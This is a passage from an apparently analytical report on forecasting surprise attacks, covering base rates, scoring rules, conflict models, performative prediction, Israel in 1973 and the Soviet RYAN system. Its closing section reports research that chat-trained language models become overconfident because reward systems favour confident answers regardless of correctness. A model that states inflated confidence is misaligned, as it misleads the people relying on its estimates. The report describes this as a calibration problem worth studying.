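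Test data can also hide how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Researchers often balance events and non-events so that a model has enough events to learn from. HCSS's *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, for instance, describes a data set of 9,736 cases, half peace and half conflict. On such data, about 95% of the alarms from B's detector would be right, so anyone using a model trained this way has to correct its output for the real base rate.

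### Small probabilities are very hard to check

Most of a warning system's estimates will be low, and low estimates are the hardest to check against experience. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of attack in each of 100 separate crises, and none of them ends in an attack. The chance of seeing no attacks was 37% if the true risk was 1% per crisis, and 90% if it was 0.1%. The outcome would be unsurprising in either case, so the record is weak evidence about which figure was correct.

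Under a statistical rule of thumb, if no attack occurs in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. (The exact bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05.) So 300 cases without an attack put the rate below about 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%. For one pair of countries and monthly forecasts, 3,000 cases means 250 years. Even over that period, a true rate of exactly 0.1% would produce three attacks on average, so a record with no attacks would be unlikely. Neighbouring months of the same crisis also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

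Real forecasting questions can also fail to distinguish between very small probabilities. About 1,200 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will Russia invade any country other than Ukraine in 2022?* (2022) just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and they settled on 1%. Russia invaded no other country that year, which fits 1% and 0.1% about equally well. In *Russia Ukraine conflict forecasting nuclear risk in 2022* (2022), most of the questions accepted only answers from 1% to 99%. Many participants thought the true chance was below 1%, so the organisers had to read every answer of 1% as "1% or less".

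Scoring rules do not solve this problem. The earlier formula for the expected Brier score implies that stating f when the true probability is p adds (f − p)² to the score on average. Stating 1% when the true probability is 0.1% therefore adds about 0.00008, which is about a nine-hundredth of the Canadian unit's score of 0.074 and would be lost in rounding. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better.

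| Stated probability | True probability | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | 50% | 0.00008 | 0.00016 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |

The Brier score penalizes all three errors equally, although the first is trivial and the other two misstate the risk by a factor of ten. The logarithmic score penalizes the second error about 40 times as heavily as the first, and the third, in which the forecaster underestimates the danger, about twice as heavily as the second. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% before an attack. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare disasters, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence. If one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%, the second will have the better score under both rules until an attack comes.

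### Russia's build-up in 2021 and the choice of reference class

When a track record can't show whether a small probability is accurate, the estimate depends heavily on the base rate, and therefore on the choice of reference class. Different reference classes can lead people watching the same troops to very different estimates, as happened in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

US intelligence and Ukrainian officials disagreed even about how many Russian soldiers were at the border. The background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), a forecasting question that opened on 10 December 2021, gave the US count as 70,000 and the Ukrainian count as more than 90,000, and mentioned a US report of Russian plans to attack with 175,000. Opinions differed much more about what the troops were for. According to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict*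 (2022), the site's users put the chance of an invasion at 35% on 12 December, 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February and 75% on 19 February, while many commentators thought it less likely. *Ukraine Warcasting*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that several forecasting platforms reacted very differently to the same news. The superforecasters' estimates moved the most, and those on the platform INFER hardly moved at all. Differences in wording explain some of this, but how much is unknown. On 11 February, for example, Metaculus users gave only an 8% chance that Russian troops would be in Kyiv that year, compared with the 65% chance they gave an invasion a day later.

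Reasonable people could compare the build-up with different sets of cases. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading. It had seized Crimea in 2014 and gone to war with Georgia in 2008. A full-scale invasion of a large European state had hardly any precedent since 1945. Each comparison suggests a different base rate, so the same evidence leads to very different conclusions. The table shows how four starting probabilities change given evidence as strong as the alarm from B's detector, which is 18 times as likely before an attack as otherwise.

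| Base rate | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |

The Metaculus forecasts can be read the same way. Between 12 December and 19 February, they rose from 35% to 75%, which multiplied the odds by about 5.6. A forecaster who started at 5% in December and gave the news the same weight would have reached only 23% five days before the invasion.

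The cases in a narrow reference class look more like the present one, but there are fewer of them, so the base rate is itself a guess. A narrow class also makes double counting easier. A forecaster who takes the base rate from crises in which one side had mobilised has already used the mobilisation and can't count it again as evidence. There is no formula for choosing the right class, but a forecaster can work out the estimate under several defensible classes and report how much it varies.

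Grabo (1987) drew on 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense in writing *Warning Intelligence*. In a typical crisis, Grabo writes, some analysts think an attack quite likely and others think it quite unlikely, and a consensus figure that conceals the split can be dangerous. Grabo adds that the minority has more often been right. That claim is less convincing because it comes from studying warning failures, where someone who was ignored was bound to have been right, and nobody keeps a record of the lone analysts who predicted attacks that never came.

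The invasion counts in favour of the higher estimates, but a single event can't show which reference class was best. It also doesn't justify giving war a higher probability in general, since the prediction platforms discussed earlier tended to overestimate the chance of military events.

### Models for data that are mostly zeros

Statistical conflict models try to make up for the shortage of cases by pooling data from many countries and months. The best-known public system is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which forecasts how many people will die each month in conflicts involving at least one state. It makes forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres wide. Because it forecasts deaths, it does not estimate anyone's intentions directly, and most of the conflicts it covers are within countries.

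*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports no deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months. In an earlier VIEWS competition, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. The organisers therefore asked entrants in the next round for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. A single expected number would hide the difference between a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths, which both average 1.2 but should not worry a government equally.

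Simple methods remained hard to beat. In February 2025, partway through a year of live forecasts, a benchmark that does no modelling, called Conflictology, led both the country and the local rankings, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge. For the local forecasts, Conflictology takes the death counts from the past 12 months in each square and treats each count as an equally likely outcome.

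*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes the models that later came first among the entries for local forecasts. The team uses a hurdle model, which has two parts. The first estimates the chance that anybody will die in a given square and month. The second is trained only on months with deaths and estimates how many people will die if anyone does. The team then generates 1,000 possible outcomes. If the first part gives a 3% chance of deaths, 30 of the outcomes come from the second part and the other 970 are zeros.

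Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. It adds up the squared error at every possible death toll, so lower scores are better. The baseline for the comparison below is a forecast of zero deaths everywhere.

| Year | Hurdle model | "No deaths anywhere" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 |
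| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

A forecast that no government could use scores only 1% to 14% worse than one of the best models available. The scores also depend more on the year than on the model, since their correlation with the number of deaths is above 0.999. To test whether such small differences matter, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts of known quality. Misplacing a tenth of the violent square-months raised the score by about 0.018 under 2018 conditions and 0.027 under 2023 conditions. Their best models beat the best simple benchmark by 0.007 on average. They reasonably conclude that the gain is real, but on this scale it is equivalent to placing another 3% or 4% of the violent square-months correctly.

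The country-level ranking of methods is more worrying for anyone choosing a warning system. The hurdle model came fifth of six on the CRPS across all countries because it always assigns a small probability to violence. About half the countries have no violence in a given year, and a forecast of zero scores slightly better for them. Among countries that did have violence, the hurdle model came first. A buyer who looked only at the ranking across all countries would choose a system that never warns about a quiet country.

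Other recent models handle the zeros differently. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, use a distribution in which zeros come either from places where the model predicts no conflict or from places at risk where nobody happens to die that month. In tests on August 2024 to July 2025, it explained on average 58% of the variation in local death tolls, against 17% for VIEWS, but in the two months with the largest errors, the two systems' typical errors were almost identical. Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, searches history for fighting that spread in a similar pattern and assumes that the present will continue the same way. On the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares and Schincariol's method in eight, while the true number of squares was seven.

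### New wars and continuing ones

These improvements mostly concern wars that have already started. Schincariol's method starts from places where people died in the previous 12 months, so it isn't designed to predict a war in a place without recent deaths. In Iacus and colleagues' results, past deaths were the main predictors for many of the worst-hit countries, including Russia, Sudan and Israel. For a large group of other countries, the available predictors carried almost no signal. Models can still score well because a few continuing wars account for so much of the variation in deaths.

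In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) forecast the month in which violence would break out in more than 190 countries, counting any death in armed conflict as an outbreak. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of the previous violence. The monthly risk of a new outbreak was close to 40% immediately after a conflict and about 0.2% after ten peaceful years. One version of their model used only the time since earlier violence, another used the topics covered in more than four million newspaper articles, and a third used both. They tested all three on months from 2005 to 2020 that were not used to train them.

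| Information used | Area under the ROC curve, all cases | After ten years without a conflict death |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The model based on past violence had an excellent overall score of 0.92, but it did no better than chance in countries that had been peaceful for a decade. Its high score mainly reflected the danger in countries with recent wars. A model based on news topics did much better in the hard cases, scoring 0.79, partly because stories about trade and the economy become scarcer before an outbreak. A score of 0.79 roughly allows a model to catch 60% of outbreaks with false alarms in 20% of quiet months. At a base rate of 0.2%, an alarm would then raise the estimated monthly risk to only 0.6%. The model failed to anticipate the violence in Belarus in August 2020.

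This evidence is mainly about violence inside countries, with much less on attacks by one state on another. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) found that the best model of international conflict used past conflicts alone, that adding other variables usually made it worse, and that even this model had low accuracy. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) found that sorting conflicts by widely used public indicators did not help predict their size. The main encouraging result comes from *Saving Human Lives* (2014), which reports that news about tensions has typically increased well before wars between states since 1902, and that it allows useful predictions more than a year ahead. This agrees with Mueller and Rauh's finding that news contains information that past violence lacks. But tension also rises before many crises that end peacefully, so predicting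 war from rising tension can still produce mostly false alarms.

Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness of conflict may come from missing data, such as the motives of the people who decide. If so, better modelling of public data can't replace a source close to A's leaders.

### When a wrong estimate changes the decision

A government can sometimes act sensibly on a very low probability. Suppose that acting costs C, and that if the attack comes, having acted averts a loss of L. With a probability of attack p, acting saves p × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

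p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule. Its threshold depends on the action the government is considering, so the same estimate can justify one action and rule out another. The table gives costs in arbitrary units and compares a correct estimate of 2% with a badly overstated one of 20%.

| Action open to B | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | At 2% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse aircraft and cancel leave | 1 | 100 | 1% | Act | Act |
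| Call up reserves | 8 | 100 | 8% | Wait | Act |
| Strike A first | 60 | 80 | 75% | Wait | Wait |

The tenfold error changes the decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the two figures. B should disperse its aircraft in either case, because the alert takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Even the detector whose alarms are wrong 98% of the time would justify dispersal, at least until repeated false alarms wear people down. Grabo gives the example of Pearl Harbor, where a judgment in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack would probably have led commanders to disperse the US fleet.

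Stating 20% when the true risk is 2% does harm when it leads to calling up reserves. The call-up uses 8 units and prevents an average loss of 2, for a net loss of 6. The opposite mistake, stating 2% when the truth is 20%, leaves the reserves at home and forgoes an average net benefit of 12.

A pre-emptive strike normally requires a high probability of attack because it turns a possible war into a certain one. The threshold falls if B's leaders believe that A's first blow would destroy their ability to fight back. If they think striking first would prevent a loss of 600 while still causing a loss of 60, the threshold is 10%, and the overstated estimate now leads them to start a war. If the true risk is 2%, the strike causes a loss of 60 and prevents an average loss of 12. This mistake does eight times as much harm as calling up the reserves needlessly, and B can't undo it.

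Mueller and Rauh applied the same logic to conflict prevention. They assumed that a conflict costs $100 billion and that an intervention costs $1 billion and works one time in four. The rule gives a threshold of 1 / (0.25 × 100), or 4%. When they searched their past forecasts for the threshold with the lowest total cost, they got 4.7%. If interventions worked only one time in twenty, the rule would give 20%, and their search gave a similar figure. At the lower threshold, only 16% of interventions would have come before an outbreak, but the policy would still have paid for itself.

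The simple rule assumes that B's action has no effect on whether A attacks. In a crisis between armed states, this is often false. As Grabo notes, large-scale mobilisation may deter an undecided opponent or may provoke a pre-emptive strike. B therefore needs to estimate the chance of attack both if it acts and if it doesn't. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage to B, and an alert would halve that damage. At a 2% risk, the expected loss without the alert is 2 units. If the alert alarms A enough to raise the risk to 4%, the expected loss is still 2 units, and B must also pay for the alert.

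## Opponents who deceive and react

The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. An opponent differs from the weather in four ways. It hides its intention, and it may not have formed one yet. It responds to what the forecaster's side does, including actions prompted by the forecast. It can also learn which signs the forecaster watches, then fake or suppress them. These differences can ruin forecasts even when the forecaster has plenty of past cases and the right base rate, and some also distort the record that would normally expose the problem.

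### Hidden intentions

A government planning an attack usually tells only a few people and offers an innocent explanation for any visible preparations. Military exercises work well as such an explanation. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) notes that the Soviet Union used exercises by the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance, as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Deception changes how strongly an alarm indicates an attack. Suppose B has the detector described earlier, and 20% of crises like this one end in an attack. The top row of the table shows how the detector performed in B's tests, and the other rows show how it performs after A has learned how it works.

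| A's behaviour | Attacks detected | False alarms | Risk after an alarm | Risk after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in B's tests | 90% | 5% | 82% | 2.6% |
| A hides real preparations | 20% | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| A also stages false ones | 20% | 45% | 10% | 27% |

A model fitted to the old data will still output a risk of 82% after an alarm and 2.6% after silence. When A only hides its preparations, the worst error is in the silent cases, where the true risk is more than six times the model's estimate. When A also stages false preparations, peace is more likely after an alarm than after silence. B's past record shows neither change, and B would need several more crises to notice one.

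An adversary can't fake everything, and some theorists of international relations expect observers to rely on costly signals. These are actions that a state with different intentions would lose too much by taking, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or scrapping weapons. A friendly speech is not a costly signal, because a hostile state could give the same one without losing anything.

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines whether leaders and intelligence services judge intentions this way. She studied American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, she found only mixed support for the theories that observers judge intentions by costly actions or military capabilities. She reports strong support for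 her own account, the selective attention thesis.

According to this account, leaders interpret signals through what they already believe. A hawkish minister may dismiss a troop withdrawal as a trick or a result of economic trouble, while a less suspicious colleague finds it reassuring. Leaders also give heavy weight to vivid information, especially impressions from meeting their counterparts, although charm is easy to fake. Intelligence services rely more on counts of weapons and forces, which they work hard to collect and know well. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo adds that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

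Her study doesn't assess who was right because, she writes, she would first have to establish what the German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be. Training a machine learning system on such material presents the same difficulty. A system trained on intelligence reports will probably copy the analysts' preference for things they can count, and one trained on speeches and memoirs may copy the leaders' preference for personal impressions. Neither set of documents contains a reliable record of the opponent's true intentions with which to correct the bias.

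### Intentions that do not exist yet

Sometimes an opponent has not yet made a decision that anyone could discover. Yarhi-Milo distinguishes expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power, from opportunistic states, which would like to extend it but have at most contingent plans. Opportunistic states will hold back when they expect heavy losses. A spy in the office of an opportunistic leader might learn only that the leader will probably attack if the target's main ally withdraws.

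Suppose the ally has a 20% chance of leaving, and A has a 60% chance of attacking if the ally leaves and a 5% chance if it stays. The chance of an attack is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%. Even a forecaster who knows everything A's leaders know about their own plans should answer 16%. Any answer close to 0% or 100% would be overconfident, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened. The estimate may also go out of date within hours if the ally announces a decision.

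### Warnings that prevent the attack

B can often change the outcome by responding to a forecast. Suppose that A would attack in seven of ten crises if B did nothing, and that B's model correctly gives each crisis a 70% chance of attack without a response. B mobilises every time, and A attacks only once. The model's Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 that B could get by always forecasting 50%. In this situation, called the warning paradox, a correct warning that prompts successful deterrence is recorded as a false alarm.

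A forecaster who had said 10% in all ten crises would have scored 0.09 on the same outcomes. If B had listened to that forecaster, it would have stayed at home and suffered seven attacks. Outcomes also don't show whether A was deterred or never meant to attack. B therefore can't tell the good model from an alarmist one until it learns what A would have done if B had stayed at home, which usually means waiting for A's archives to open.

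Retraining makes the problem worse. If B's engineers adjust the model to fit its record, its estimated chance of attack will fall to 10% in the next ten crises. B will then stop mobilising, A will attack seven times, and the engineers will raise the estimate to 70% again. The estimate can alternate between 10% and 70% indefinitely, even if the engineers make no statistical errors.

Machine learning researchers call a forecast that changes the outcomes it is scored on a performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea its standard formal statement in 2020. Let θ stand for the model's settings and ℓ for the loss, such as the squared error. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people act on the model's forecasts. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the outcomes it helps to bring about:

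PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the distribution stays the same whatever the model forecasts, so changing θ affects only the forecasts, but here it also affects the outcomes. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, and the stable and optimal models can differ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the outcomes respond only weakly to changes in the model. Their result does not cover a government that mobilises as soon as a forecast crosses a threshold, because its response is strong.

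For a single yes-or-no event, let p(f) be the chance of an attack after the forecaster states a probability of f. The forecast is calibrated only if f = p(f). The table shows what this implies if B mobilises whenever the forecast is 50% or more.

| Effect of mobilising on A | Risk if B does nothing | Risk if B mobilises | Calibrated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Deters A | 70% | 10% | None |
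| Provokes A | 10% | 95% | 10% and 95% |

When mobilising deters A, every possible forecast is wrong, because any forecast below 50% leaves the risk at 70% and any higher forecast cuts it to 10%. A forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated in the long run against any sequence of events, but that doesn't make the individual forecasts useful. When mobilising provokes A, forecasts of 10% and 95% are both perfectly calibrated, but the 95% forecast makes war much more likely. It also has the lower expected Brier score, 0.0475 compared with 0.09, so training a system to minimise its score would favour that forecast.

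B already needs two estimates for the cost-loss rule, one if it acts and one if it doesn't, and keeping them separate avoids some of this. In the deterrence case, the right answer is "70% if we do nothing, 10% if we mobilise", and both figures hold whatever B decides. But in each crisis, B can test only the estimate for the option it chose. If B always mobilises when the danger looks greatest, it will never find out whether the 70% figures were accurate.

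### Egypt's mobilisations in 1973

Israel's experience in 1973 challenges the view that forecasters should learn from their false alarms. By most accounts, Egypt called up reservists and sent them home more than twenty times that year. In the spring, its preparations looked so threatening that Israel went on a costly alert, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came. At the start of October, Egypt again massed troops along the Suez Canal and called it an exercise. Zeira's directorate still rated war as unlikely on 5 October. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, hours after a warning from a well-placed source had persuaded Israel's leaders to call up the reserves.

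It was reasonable to lower the estimate after each harmless mobilisation, but only up to a point. After 20 of them, the risk for the next one could still be as high as about 14% under the rule for rare events given earlier. That rule also assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the others. Egypt repeated its mobilisations partly so that a real one would look like the rest, exploiting the habit of learning from experience that makes forecasters accurate elsewhere.

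A calibration check might not have caught the mistake even afterwards. Suppose a forecaster had given a 2% chance of war at each of 22 harmless mobilisations and again at the one that preceded the attack. If 2% had been right every time, there would still have been a 37% chance of at least one attack in the 23 cases, so a single attack would be only weak evidence that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

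The spring alarm may not have been false. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, later wrote that he hadn't intended to attack in May and had wanted Israel to believe he would. According to other accounts, he postponed a real plan. If Israel's alert contributed to a postponement, the people who warned of war in the spring were right, and Zeira gained credibility from an outcome they had helped produce.

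Israeli analysts also judged Egypt's intentions mainly by its capabilities, believing that it would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. This theory came from good intelligence about Egyptian thinking, but the analysts kept using it for another year after Sadat decided in late 1972 to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

### A Soviet computer model of American intentions

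The Soviet Union tried to guard against a surprise attack with a computer model and a worldwide effort to collect signs of an attack. Both are known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". Much of what is public about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government declassified it in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

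The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

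The model used all this to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and preferred 70. Below 40 percent, they thought, it would be dangerously inferior. By 1984 the model put the figure at 45 percent. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, received monthly reports from the model.

The figure of 45 describes capability. It became a warning about intentions only because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. Data on currency reserves could not test that assumption, and adding more elements would only have made the model look more scientific. The output also wasn't a probability and had no time limit, so no event could have shown it was wrong. The weights came from a single war, in which Germany was the attacker. The review suggests that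 the model may nonetheless have impressed Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

The KGB's computer model had an uncertain influence on Soviet leaders. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, writes that the KGB used the model in early 1981 to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That May, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to look for signs of it. Fischer compares the estimate to a long-range forecast and the reaction to a hurricane alert. But his source for the estimate is a newspaper article, and he says something is missing from the explanation of the alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the model's effect on the Politburo unclear and found no sign that the model was connected to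 any military plans.

### How a demand for signs can produce them

KGB stations abroad received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981. Andropov had set a short deadline, and some officers in the field thought the instructions were badly conceived as a result. In February 1983, Moscow sent the London station a permanent assignment with seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Officers had to watch the places where leaders would make nuclear decisions and shelter from an attack, estimate how much blood was in blood banks, and monitor the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing.

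Other requests covered the flow of gold on Wall Street, sales of rare paintings, slaughterhouses and post offices. A later KGB catalogue listed 292 indicators, and East Germany's foreign intelligence service said in 1986 that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. Many were sensible, such as changes in military communications and the movements of the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Others, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for war. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would have to appear to indicate war.

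With so many indicators, some will almost always appear by chance. Suppose each of the 226 has a 5% chance of appearing in a quiet two-week period, independently of the others. An observer should then expect about 11 signs of nuclear war every two weeks, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 100,000. Headquarters can interpret the signs only if it knows how often they appear in peacetime.

Officers' incentives add to the problem. None of the London officers who reported on politics and worked on RYAN believed an American surprise attack was near, but they still sent alarming material because Moscow had asked for it. In March 1984, the station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The same month, a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the station reported a local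 campaign for blood donors, Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

The reports reached Moscow without their context or specific sources, so readers there couldn't see how weak the evidence was. They might also have counted the same evidence more than once. If a news story is twice as likely to appear before an attack as at other times, an analyst who sees it should double the estimated odds of an attack. But if five stations send the story without naming the newspaper and the analyst treats their reports as independent, the estimated odds rise by a factor of 32. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' anxiety produced more reports, which made the leaders more anxious.

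It is harder to say how strong that cycle was. Much of the account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Schaefer and colleagues also quote the last chairman of the KGB, who dismissed RYAN as "window dressing" and said it amounted to regular reports that no country was about to attack. The London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports.

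The KGB understood at least part of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in August 1984 between the East German service that Wolf led and Lev Shapkin, a KGB general. Shapkin warned against being deceived by the many Western measures that might look like preparations for an attack. He also pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always ready, so a real attack might set off only some of the indicators. The KGB had decided not to give its field officers the full list of indicators, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate reports. This was sensible, because officers who don't know exactly what headquarters hopes to hear can't simply report it, but the decision came nearly three years after the first instructions.

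### The war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year it tested new communications procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to a general alert. The Soviet Union reacted more strongly than in earlier years. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions, put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and stopped most other military flights for a week, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and check for signs of a nuclear attack. The London station connected this order with RYAN.

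The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike, and that military leaders may have suspected that Able Archer was cover for one. It wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It also admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge, and US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

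The Board was harsher about American analysts, who had to estimate what the Soviets believed about American intentions. In estimates issued in May and August 1984, the intelligence agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board called both estimates overconfident because the agencies had little intelligence about the leaders' thinking. Analysts had also assumed that Soviet units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. The Board wanted analysts to set out several scenarios in such estimates and judge how likely each one was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance that the Soviet fear was real could have justified a less provocative exercise.

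Miles, the main sceptic, argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about the exercise. According to Miles, the link between RYAN and Able Archer depends on Gordievsky's testimony, and none of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out shows it directly. Historians who have worked most with Eastern European archives tend to be the most doubtful that war was close. Memoirs by Soviet officials discuss the airliner that Soviet forces shot down that September but don't mention Able Archer. In 1981, Andropov privately told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

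The evidence is strongest that Soviet leaders were afraid. The CIA's director, William Casey, cast doubt on the idea that their fear was all propaganda when he told Reagan in June 1984 that the Soviet measures carried real military and economic costs, which makes them costly signals in the sense described earlier. Fischer describes how American naval and air operations near the Soviet Union used concealment and deception to defeat its warning systems, which also gave the Soviets reason to distrust what they saw. The evidence that Soviet leaders came close to striking first is much weaker, and the evidence that the computer model pushed them towards it is weaker still. Some gaps in the evidence may never be filled, because the KGB's archives remain largely inaccessible and the censored passages in the American review hide many of its sources.

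### What a calibration record could have shown

Nobody can score RYAN's record, because it collected signs of an attack instead of probabilities. If Moscow had required every fortnightly report to state the chance of an American nuclear attack in the next two weeks, it would have had about 160 rounds of forecasts and no attacks between February 1983 and April 1989, when the last known monthly summaries appeared.

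| Stated chance per fortnight | Chance of no attack in one year, if correct | Chance of no attack in 160 fortnights, if correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 77% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 98% |

A station that kept putting the risk of war at 10% per fortnight would have looked badly overconfident after a year or two. Detecting this would have been useful because a false belief in imminent war was the error most likely to make Soviet leaders strike first. But the whole record could not have ruled out a risk of 1% per fortnight, which amounts to 23% a year. A defender of RYAN could also have argued that the United States held back because it saw Soviet forces on alert, and the scores could not have refuted that.

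Asking for probabilities would also have helped sooner, because the London officers doubted that an attack was coming but the reporting system gave them no place to say so. If Moscow had asked each of them for a number, it would probably have received very low ones alongside the story about blood donors. Moscow could also have measured how often blood drives and missile exercises occurred in ordinary months, and scored its stations on questions that resolve quickly, such as whether an exercise would end on schedule. Bad scores would have been a reason to distrust the stations' warnings, though good scores would not have proved that they could foresee a nuclear attack.

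The American estimates of 1984 would have been harder to score, because they concerned what Soviet leaders believed. November had passed peacefully, which was consistent with either genuine fear or propaganda. The agencies accepted in 1988 that the fear had been real, and the Board agreed in 1990, but historians still dispute how deep it went. If an analyst had put the chance of genuine fear at 10% in 1984, there would still be no agreed outcome to score it against.

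## How models lose calibration in unfamiliar conditions

A model can do well in every calibration test and still be badly overconfident in the next crisis, even if the opponent is not attempting deception. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested the model and those in which a government uses it. The harm depends partly on how the model produces its probabilities.

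### Where a model's probability comes from

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "attack" and "no attack". It calculates a number for each category, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the logit for "attack" is 2 points higher than the other, the probability of "attack" is 88%, and if it is 4 points higher, 98%. Developers usually train classifiers with the logarithmic score. Once a classifier gets nearly all its training cases right, further training can still improve that score by raising the probabilities it gives the correct categories from, say, 95% to 99.9%. The classifier then gives similarly extreme probabilities to new cases, where it makes more mistakes.

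A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A developer who asks whether A will attack B within 30 days can look up the probability of "yes". These probabilities are often well calibrated on exam-style questions until developers train the model to be a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two possible reasons for the change. The reward systems used in this training tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are right, and training on human preferences can concentrate the probability on one answer, leaving less for others that might be correct.

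Users of commercial systems often can't see token probabilities, so they ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, and may imitate how people write when they sound sure of themselves.

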